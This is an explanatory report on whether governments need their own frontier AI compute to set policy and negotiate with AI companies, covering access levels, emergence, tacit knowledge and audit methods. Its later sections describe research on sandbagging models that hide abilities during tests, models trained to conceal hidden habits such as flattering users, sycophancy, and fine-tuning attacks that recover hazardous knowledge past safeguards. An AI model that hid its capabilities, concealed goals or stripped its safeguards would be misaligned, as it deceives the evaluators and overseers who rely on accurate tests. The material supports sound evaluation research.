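# Do governments need their own access to frontier AI compute to make policy and negotiate with industry?

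## What would hands-on access to frontier compute mean for a government?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a handful of private companies build nearly all of them. Governments have to write policy for these models and bargain with the companies over testing, safeguards and release dates. People who work on AI policy disagree about what officials need in order to do this well. Some hold that a government needs its own experts who have worked directly with large models on large computers, because much of what matters about the models is never written down. Others think that good analysts, outside evaluators (bodies that test models and are independent of both the developer and the government) and a legal power to demand information are enough and cost far less.

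Hands-on access affects how a government decides, for example, whether to believe a company that says the model it is about to release is safe. The United States set out a procedure for this in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order creates no authority for mandatory licensing.

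So the officials have at most a month with the model and the company's report on it, and this order gives them no power to stop the release. They could spend that time checking whether the report is internally consistent, or attacking the model themselves if they have people who know how. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these the framework provides for. The White House finalised it in August, but CBS News reported in September that the text was still not public (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

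### Some vocabulary

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips that can do many calculations at once. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also counts software, servers, cabling and cooling as compute, so the number of chips a government announces describes only part of it.

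Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The total FLOP used to train a model is a common measure of its scale. FLOPS, with a capital S, instead means operations *per second* and measures a machine's speed. An exascale computer, the top class of supercomputer when Davies and Vipra wrote, does 10^18 operations a second. Running at full speed for 100 days, it would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

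Training produces a model by feeding large amounts of data, much of it text from the internet, through a neural network and gradually adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Whoever holds the weights can run, alter and inspect the model, and everyone else needs the holder's permission. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development, but also notes that a company can run many copies of a model at once after release, so inference can need a lot of hardware too.

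A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so a model can lose the label within a year. Frontier compute is compute on the scale that the leading companies use to train such models or to run them intensively. Few public bodies have anything close to it. Klyman, Bao and colleagues noted in a 2024 Stanford policy brief, *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, that Princeton University announced a purchase of 300 Nvidia H100 chips, the best GPUs then available, in the same week that Meta announced one of 350,000. Those figures are out of date, but they illustrate the size of the gap.

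### Six levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from reading a PDF to running a training project that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so this section splits it into six levels.

1. Reading papers and company reports. An official can go through the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model and check whether the tests in it cover the risk her ministry worries about. The law can widen what she gets to read. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the US Congress on 10 November 2026 would, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, oblige developers to hand the NSA information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, along with the model itself.

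2. Using the public product, or the API (application programming interface), the channel through which other software sends requests to a model and gets answers back. Here an official can write her own exam and set it to every model on the market. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes an exam that would suit the purpose. The company Scale AI built it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small government body that tests AI models, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. They got about half the questions right, with the best at about 67%, and they mostly answered even when they had flagged a question as open to misuse. In principle,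 an ordinary customer account is enough to run a question set like this.

3. Privileged access to a company's model. This could be a version from before the public release, or one with the safeguards off, meaning without the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. An official could ask such a version for working attack code and see how good the code is, where the public version would return a refusal. The 30-day window in the American order belongs here. So does much of the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. It receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with developers, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The company has to agree, and it can set terms.

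4. Running and altering open-weight models on chips that the government controls. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so no company has to agree, and no company sees the questions. An official could give the model a little extra training (fine-tuning) to strip out its safeguards, and time how long that takes. Congress has a live decision of this sort in front of it: MeriTalk also describes a bill to bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from US government devices. An agency with a few isolated machines could load one of these models and probe it before taking a view.

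5. Training mid-sized models. A government team could train the same model twice, once with virology papers in the data and once without, and measure whether the dangerous knowledge goes missing. Nobody has fixed where "mid-sized" ends. The hardware is roughly what a well-equipped public institution can own: Klyman and colleagues list 384 H100s at Harvard, 600 on order at the University of Texas at Austin, and more than 10,000 at Switzerland's national supercomputing centre.

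6. Training at the frontier. Government engineers would watch new capabilities appear in the course of a training run, and they would know from their own accounts what a safety measure costs in time and money. This is the expensive one. Klyman and colleagues put the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra, a leading model of 2023, at almost $200 million. In the same year governments produced two notable machine-learning models and industry produced 51. Jack Clark (2022), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a Twitter thread that no Western government had a secret team building very large general models.

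Each higher level lets the expert change more, but the model is not necessarily more capable. A tester with privileged access may be working with the most capable model in existence and be unable to examine its internals, while a team that trains its own mid-sized model can examine every part of a much weaker system.

Strictly speaking, only level 6 and running frontier-sized models intensively require frontier compute. Levels 4 and 5 require government-controlled chips, but far fewer of them, and at levels 2 and 3 the company's machines can do most of the computing. A government can therefore get much hands-on experience without frontier compute, and anyone who argues that it needs such experience still has to say which level is necessary.

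### Chips, models and people

In arguments about government capacity, people often conflate owning chips, having access to models, and employing staff who can use both. A government can have any one of these without the others.

Davies and Vipra use "public compute" for schemes in which government money gives particular groups access to computing. They sort these into general-purpose supercomputers, AI-focused machines such as the UK's AI Research Resource, networks of smaller data centres, and vouchers for commercial cloud services. Most existing schemes mainly serve researchers, so a country could spend billions on them without anyone in the ministry that writes its AI policy running a model.

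Having chips also does not give a government access to frontier models. In September 2026, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the US government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the two companies' models went to partners. AISI wrote in a letter the same month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Britain still had AISI's staff and its AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI, but neither could supply the weights of another country's models.

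In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that British testers would get the latest models after all, a result achieved through diplomacy. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

People are the easiest of the three to overlook, because hiring them is less visible than opening a new facility. Sastry and colleagues list human capital as an input to AI separate from data, algorithms and compute. Their example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose inventors had about as much data and compute as other researchers. Testing also takes skill, because someone has to choose the right tools and prompts and give the model enough running time to show the most it can do, a process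 called elicitation. Clark similarly said that governments may have access to models and still get little from them unless someone spends hours exploring them.

CAISI works in the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where chips and models are not scarce. Yet it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

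### Informing policy and negotiating

This report examines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that officials need hands-on experience to inform policy, and the second is that they need it to negotiate with industry.

To inform policy, officials need to know which capabilities to worry about, where to put a threshold, and whether a test measures what its designers think it does. If hands-on experience helps with this, officials who have it should catch mistakes that equally well-read officials without it miss. Negotiating means getting a company (or another government) to agree to something, such as earlier access or a later release. Knowledge helps here too, because the company starts out knowing far more about its model than the officials do (economists call this information asymmetry). But a negotiator also needs leverage, much of which comes from the outside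 option, meaning what each party can do if the talks fail.

Britain had the knowledge but not enough leverage. NDTV Profit describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, yet ministers still had to lobby Washington for access to the newest ones.

The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give the government leverage over developers by law. The NSA would get 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying it. If the agency failed to finish in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway, so the leverage would depend largely on whether the NSA had the staff to meet the deadline.

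### Who takes which side

Clark, who helped found one of the companies that governments now bargain with, wants governments to have their own hands-on experience. In the 2022 thread he argued that people who have only handled small models have faulty assumptions about large ones. Klyman and colleagues want much more public money for compute, but for universities, which they think could be a more neutral arbiter in policy debates than industry. Gottheimer wants mandatory government reviews and says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. As MeriTalk describes his bill, it would require companies to provide their models and paperwork but does not call for a government supercomputer.

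On the other side, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have promoted independent evaluation firms as a check on their companies, although the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes a middle position, in which the expertise is public but outside the agency that decides. It objects that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it, and proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess models independently, while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

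Davies and Vipra have a different worry: a government's spending on its own AI capability may strengthen the companies it wanted to depend on less, because there are few independent alternatives to the infrastructure of the largest technology firms.

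## Why do some people hold that analysis cannot replace experience?

Jack Clark made much of his case for hands-on government experience in his Twitter thread of 6 August 2022. He had promised one "spicy take about AI policy" for every like, and the result is a long list of blunt assertions with hardly any evidence attached. But Clark had watched AI policy from inside two of the companies concerned, having been policy director at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. Other writers fill in parts of the case. Put in order, it runs like this:

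1. Large models behave in ways that small ones do not.
2. Part of what practitioners know is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing and cannot fully write it down.
3. People with large computers see future capabilities years before everyone else.
4. Officials without this knowledge depend on what companies tell them.
5. So governments need experience of their own.

### Do large models behave differently from small ones?

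Clark's complaint about the "broken assumptions" of people who handle only small models rests on a stronger claim, that it is impossible to study some problems without large ones. Two months before his thread, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had collected evidence for something like this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP did far better than chance.

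The table gives four of their thresholds. The last column shows the time an exascale computer would need at full speed, which real training runs never reach.

| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) | Model | Minimum time on an exascale computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3 | 6 hours |
| Solving maths word problems better by reasoning step by step | 1.3 × 10^23 | LaMDA | 1.5 days |
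| Answering trick questions truthfully | 5.0 × 10^23 | Gopher | 6 days |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM | 29 days |

The paper's clearest example of a broken assumption is instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on tasks phrased as instructions. In one experiment, it worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters (weights) or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. A laboratory that owned only the smaller models would have had good reason to conclude that the technique was useless. But another team soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues accept that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data can lower it.

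People at the frontier make this kind of mistake too. GPT-3 failed the word-meaning test in the last row of the table, and its developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. GPT-3's developers had worked with one of the largest models of the day but did not foresee what a larger one would do.

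Other researchers doubt that the jumps are real. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and only a perfect answer counts. As a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its expected score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady progress looks like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

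Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, acknowledging that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that a finer measure, based on the probability a model gives to the right answer, improved while the ordinary score was still near chance. But they could not use the finer measure to predict when the ordinary score would rise sharply.

Later work has not fully settled the matter. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their average error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that some jumps can be predicted. They fine-tuned smaller models on a task, which made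 the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used the results to estimate where it would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they could tell whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

Officials often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether attack code breaks into a power company's network. If it does, it matters little to them that the model had been improving steadily at the first nine of ten steps. So the claim that large models behave differently holds up well enough for policy. The critics add that a skilled tester can sometimes predict a jump by measuring partial success. That takes practice, and the fine-tuning method also requires weights that the tester can alter, but a government can have both without training a frontier model. Officials have to work with large models to learn how they behave, and they can use models that others have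 trained.

### What do practitioners know that they do not write down?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He wrote that "we can know more than we can tell," and used the example of recognising a face among thousands without being able to explain how.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons design, a field in which governments keep thorough records. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they interviewed weapons designers. The designers relied on computer simulations, but these were approximations, and it took judgement to know when to trust one. New designers acquired that judgement over years of working beside experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough,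 the skill could die out even if the documents survived.

Clark makes a similar claim about AI. He says that papers leave out details that look trivial but are essential to making a system work, and that people in most labs spend time spotting the "hidden facts" in other labs' papers. Much of this knowledge is not tacit in Polanyi's sense. If a company leaves a training setting out of a paper, somebody there could quickly write it down, and a law could require the company to hand it over. Experience is irreplaceable only for the rest, such as the sense that a surprising test result comes from a bug in the test rather than the model.

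The knowledge that only experience provides matters most to a government in testing. *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023), an essay on the body that later became AISI, compares evaluating a modern AI system to crossing a car park full of rakes that swing up and hit you in the face. The software is poor or undocumented, and the tests are complicated and easy to misuse. Clark reports hundreds of conversations in which policymakers assumed that reliable tests for things like fairness already existed. Someone who has tried to run such a test probably won't write a law that depends on one. However, Clark needs only a paragraph to explain the general problem to readers who have never run a test. A paragraph can't teach more specific things, such as which of this month's tests are broken and how.

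Economists have a related idea called absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced it in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) to explain why companies pay for research when they could wait and copy other people's. They argued that research produces new things and also keeps a company able to recognise, absorb and apply useful outside knowledge. The harder that knowledge is to learn, the more research of its own a company needs. Their survey data on American manufacturers fitted this, but the evidence was indirect because it measured how much companies spent on research, not how well they learned.

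One can make the same argument about ministries as about manufacturers. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, propose that governments measure AI systems continuously and do much of the work in-house. They expect this to create a group of public servants who can analyse advanced technology and who will end up advising other departments too. They also expect the results to be more useful, because those doing the measuring would work close to policymakers. On this view, a government that outsources all its testing misses most of what it could learn by doing the work itself, even though it receives the reports.

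### Can experience go out of date?

Absorptive capacity has to be maintained. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer notice important developments in it.

Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI supercomputers at Microsoft, came away from the ISC 2024 supercomputing conference in Hamburg with a similar worry. Attendees included people who run some of the largest public computers in the world. *ISC'24 recap* (Lockwood, 2024) describes many attendees speaking very confidently about AI from "an outdated understanding of the state of the art". One questioner thought running language models makes completely different demands on hardware from training them, although any machine that can train a model can also run it. One session spent an uncomfortably long time on how to support two kinds of cluster-management software, a problem that Lockwood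 says cloud companies find trivial.

His main example was a talk by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, home of the exascale computer Aurora. As Lockwood heard it, Stevens argued that science needs its own trillion-parameter models and that the US government should provide $25 billion. Lockwood thought this had been the leading view two years earlier. Since then, developers had found ways to get much better results without adding parameters, and he thought most scientific uses needed far smaller models. One of Stevens's slides described gathering requirements from more than 1,300 researchers. Lockwood thought that by the time such a community agreed on a plan, it would be years out of date.

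Lockwood's account is one man's impression of a few conference sessions. He says he is not an AI expert, and he compares public centres with cloud services that his employer sells. But the people he criticised worked with enormous computers every day, and by his account that had not kept them current on AI. People who use a supercomputer to simulate physics learn mostly about that kind of simulation, and not much about AI.

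Some speakers also impressed Lockwood. Mohamed Wahib of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, described the problems of building generative AI for science in a way that struck Lockwood as coming from someone who had tried it. Simon McIntosh-Smith explained how Bristol had part of Isambard-AI working nine months after the first discussions in August 2023. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that debuted in the same rankings, had been under contract for five years. Lockwood could hear the difference that recent experience of the right kind made. A government that wants this benefit has to keep its staff working on current models, which buying a large computer does not guarantee.

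### Do people with large computers see the future early?

Clark wrote that anyone with decent compute gets to see "the sorts of models that will be everywhere in 3-5 years", and so has a huge information advantage over everyone else. He did not say where the 3-5 year figure came from.

The estimate also combines two delays. A company may have a working model for months before releasing it, and after the release it can take years for models like it to spread through the economy. An official with an ordinary customer account doesn't have to wait for that spread, because she can use the model on the day it comes out. To use it before release, she needs privileged access or a job at the company. Clark doesn't say how much of his three to five years comes from each delay. The split matters a good deal, because officials can avoid the second delay with a customer account, which costs almost nothing.

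A year before the thread, Whittlestone and Clark had been fairly optimistic about what outsiders could see. They pointed out that the AI systems that were surprising governments had been in research and development for well over a decade. Anyone who tracked standard public tests of image or speaker recognition could have warned ministers that commercial products were on the way. They also thought that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, gave a rough indication of what future systems would do. In a footnote they ruled out privileged access for governments, which would study what was commercially available and seek no more information than a standard customer could expect.

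In the 2022 thread, Clark instead stressed how hard it is to predict what a larger model will be able to do. The two positions are compatible, because scaling laws predict a model's average error well but are much less useful for predicting whether it will have a particular skill. But the optimistic position relied on companies publishing their work, and they have become more secretive. Lockwood observed in 2024 that the developers of the leading models had stopped advertising their models' parameter counts.

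*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. The paper recommends whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. A government supercomputer would not replace these measures. Its staff would see what their own models can do, but unless they kept pace with the leading companies, they would learn little about what those companies were about to release.

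Early knowledge of what AI systems can do is also useless if it never reaches the people who decide. Clark advises showing them a real system, because he thinks a live demonstration has a hundred times the impact of a polished memo. The number is rhetorical, but the point is plausible, since many of the policy people he met believed that no machine-learning system could really be smart and did not change their minds as the systems improved. A company can also give demonstrations, but it will choose what to show, while a government with its own testers can ask for a demonstration the company would have left out.

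### Do officials depend on what companies tell them?

Clark, who works in AI policy himself, says that a surprisingly large share of AI policy work at big technology companies consists of getting governments to look at one area of progress and away from another. He says some people in frontier AI policy think it legitimate to keep governments almost entirely ignorant of how fast the frontier is moving, and he disagrees. He names nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim, but an industry insider has little to gain by inventing it.

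In the taskforce essay, Clark argues that officials who cannot do technical work themselves either get "brainwashed by technical industry actors" or write papers too abstract to be useful. Von Knebel makes a similar argument in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila. The expertise needed to govern frontier AI is almost entirely inside the companies governments would regulate, which makes it easy for those companies to steer the rules in their favour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, from the University of California institute IGCC, contrasts AI with the internet, where the state moved first while private capital waited. AI companies already had the data, the programmers and eventually the compute, so public institutions had little chance to help lay the foundations.

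Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not build the capacity to measure AI. Companies would exploit the gap to release harmful products. Information asymmetries would widen, so new products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried laws. Other interests, most likely the private sector, would fund measurement schemes that suited commercial needs. The third prediction looks at least partly right in 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promote outside evaluators whose access their companies control.

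Governments also buy from AI companies, and they risk being overcharged or sold something that doesn't work. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, blame decades of contracting out for a loss of skill inside the US government, and cite the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act website. They argue that if the government hired people to build AI systems, those people could also judge private AI services more accurately, and fewer contracts would go wrong. They do not test this prediction by comparing agencies that have builders with agencies that don't. The argument also applies only partly to regulation, because experience building AI is more obviously useful for judging whether a product does its job than for finding out what else it can do, which is what a regulator needs to know.

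Officials can also ask experts who work for neither government nor the companies, so the claim that they depend on companies is too strong. Whittlestone and Clark themselves cite Gender Shades, a 2018 research project that tested commercial computer vision systems from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and others and found that they performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems in response. The researchers studied products already on the market, without a government supercomputer. However, they built on a dataset and a method from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that went on to test more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019. Outside experts can free officials from relying on the developer, but in this case they were better able to do so because a public agency had already done some of the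 technical work.

### Does it follow that governments need their own experience?

Clark ended the taskforce essay by warning that governments have "a very limited period of time" to develop regulatory capacity that gives them leverage over private developers. Otherwise, he expected companies to capture the regulators and quietly take over decisions about the technology. He wrote the essay on paternity leave and said his views might not match Anthropic's. Anthropic is one of the companies that governments would gain leverage over, although a company that already tests its models heavily might not object to its rivals having to do the same.

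The capacity he had in mind was quite modest. He thought the taskforce's top priority should be the ability to put questions to frontier models, and that about 90% of this analysis would probably need only an API. It should run a model from its weights mainly when no API existed, as with Meta's LLaMA after it leaked. He wanted the taskforce to use the public cloud because he considered government supercomputers and data centres slow-moving and outdated. The staff he listed total 15 to 20 people, and he said none of them needed to know how to train a large model, which he called far more expensive and part of the "speculative and barely documented side of AI".

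That last remark is a problem for the argument from tacit knowledge. If the important knowledge is unwritten, officials would find most of it in the barely documented side of AI, which Clark told the taskforce to avoid. He seems to have thought that a government could learn enough by testing models that other people had trained.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, also argue that legislatures and regulators lack specialised technical knowledge, but they propose a different remedy. Governments would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, so much of the expertise could be outside the state. Sitaraman and Pascal want publicly owned data centres and models, but for several reasons, including independence from a few powerful firms and research into problems that the market neglects. Their point about expertise supports hiring people who build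 AI systems, but it does not establish how large those systems have to be.

One can accept that large models behave differently from small ones, that some knowledge is tacit, that insiders see things early and that companies mislead officials, and still deny that a government needs frontier compute. These claims establish that need only if officials cannot learn what they need from cheaper kinds of access, even with outside experts and a legal power to demand information. Defending that premise would require naming a decision that officials would get wrong with all of that help but right if their own engineers had trained a frontier model. The most likely examples concern training itself, which a tester who receives only the finished model cannot observe.

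## What can be learned at each level of access?

Officials who write rules for frontier models need answers to roughly six questions, and they can answer most of them without training a model. For each question, the table gives the lowest of the six access levels that produces a useful answer. These matches are judgements based on the evidence in the rest of this section.

| Question | Lowest useful level | What stays uncertain |
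|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | 2 (public product) after release, 3 (privileged access) before it | Whether a longer test would show more |
| Do its safeguards hold? | 2 to show that they fail, 3 for some confidence that they hold | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
| What could it do after fine-tuning? | 3 if the company allows fine-tuning, 4 (own chips) for an open-weight model | What someone with more skill or data could get |
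| Why does it behave as it does? | 4 for an open-weight model, 3 with a view of the internals for a closed one | A good deal, because the methods are immature |
| Is the company's account of its training true? | 1 (reading), with a legal right to records and staff | Whatever the company did not record |
| What would a rule cost a developer? | 1 for delay and paperwork, 5 (training mid-sized models) for effects on the model | Whether the result holds at frontier scale |

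Training at the frontier (level 6) isn't the lowest useful level for any of them, though the last question comes close to needing it.

### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of a system the auditor can see. With black-box access, she sends inputs and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. With white-box access, she has the whole model: its weights, its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt) and its gradients (which show how the output would shift if those numbers changed). She can also fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers how the company made and deployed the model, including training data, code, documents, internal test results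 and help from staff.

A customer account gives black-box access. Most privileged access is also black-box, with extras such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. An open-weight model on the government's own chips gives white-box access. Outside-the-box access is like level 1, but with much more informative documents.

Casper and his co-authors argue that black-box tests can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to try. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, she can compare answers, but if they match, she has learned only about the questions she asked. With white-box access, she can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier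 fails, the model is probably not tracking the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than matching answers, but it isn't proof, since the classifier might be a poor one.

A professional auditor of algorithms disagreed in a blog post, mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), and attributed the paper's view to academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that black-box results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Both sides can be right about different systems. An auditor can find out whether a hiring tool rejects more women by running realistic applications through it and counting the rejections. She can't find the worst thing a general-purpose model could do for a determined attacker in the same way, because she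 can't list the realistic inputs in advance.

A government can get white-box access without its own compute or a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe how the company could keep the model on its servers while auditors run whatever analysis they like through a special interface. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

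Companies have been slow to offer white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators had not yet piloted it on any closed model. The paper also includes time in its classification of access, since an evaluator with a week can do little with deep access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations.

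### What a model can do depends on how long it runs

When an official tests a model, its score depends heavily on inference compute, meaning how long she lets the model work and how many attempts she gives it. To save money, testers usually cap the number of tokens per attempt. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what models can do beyond those caps. The team, most of whom work at AISI, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five tests with budgets well above the usual ones. They let each model keep submitting new answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was right.

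| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
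| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results on the software tests improved little, partly because testers already run them with large budgets. The mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot from model to model.

In a reanalysis of earlier data from 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they hit the cap of 50 million tokens. Their scores at the cap are therefore lower bounds, and nobody knows how much higher they would score with more tokens. Newer models also made better use of large token budgets. A security official who tests each generation with the same small budget will probably underestimate the latest model by more than the one before, and think progress is slower than it is.

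Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9 points to the model's score without feedback and 25 when the software reported whether each answer was right. Hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether they got in, so a test that provides it is more realistic for such attacks.

Other researchers have found that a larger budget sometimes makes little or no difference. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that models did better with larger budgets on a set of offensive security tasks, but on a defensive set the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some of the others. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a higher reasoning budget raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's score stayed within 3.7 points at every setting. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that the two models it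 examined achieved most of their successes with fewer than 2.5 million tokens. A tester cannot know beforehand whether a small budget will be enough, so she has to run the large test to find out.

Giving one model five attempts at each of the 71 hacking exercises, with 50 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 18 billion tokens, which is expensive. The government can run these tests without its own chips, but it needs either a large budget or a company willing to provide the tokens. If the company also limits how fast testers can send requests, they may run out of time before they can use all the tokens.

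### Safeguards, and what a little training can undo

A tester who prompts a public model into helping with a forbidden task has proved that its safeguards can fail. If she fails, she has learned much less, because someone more inventive may still succeed.

Privileged access lets a government evaluator test each safeguard separately. A refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter that screens its inputs and outputs, and a customer can't easily tell which. If the company turns the filter off and the model then answers freely, only the filter was blocking those requests, and anyone who stole the weights would get the model without it.

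She can learn still more by fine-tuning the model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a small open-weight model and applied eight methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They then tried to recover the knowledge with clever prompts or by altering the model. Prompts recovered little, but altering the model recovered most of the knowledge for seven of the eight methods, and a little fine-tuning was often enough.

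So a tester with only prompts would have passed models that still contained what the developer claimed to have removed. Testing by fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune, but it is also useful for closed ones. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually recovered at least as much as the best prompt did, and that the two results tended to be correlated. A tester who can fine-tune a closed model therefore gets a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) might release.

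A model could also hide an ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, staged a contest at AISI to see whether testers would notice. One team trained two of five models to underperform. The other team had 160 working hours to find the two, using prompts, transcripts and the models' activations. It identified one of them, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three normal models.

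The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example from the test restored each underperforming model's full performance. But training sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so the testers still classified only two of the five correctly. Training is still good enough for most policy purposes, because an official mainly needs to know what a model can do, and training revealed that whether or not the model had been sandbagging. The contest doesn't show that today's commercial models sandbag, since the first team had deliberately built models that did.

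### Why a model behaves as it does

Casper and colleagues expected white-box tools to be particularly good at explaining a model's behaviour. The best test of that so far gave a mixed result. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to reveal it. They then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and counted how often it identified the habit.

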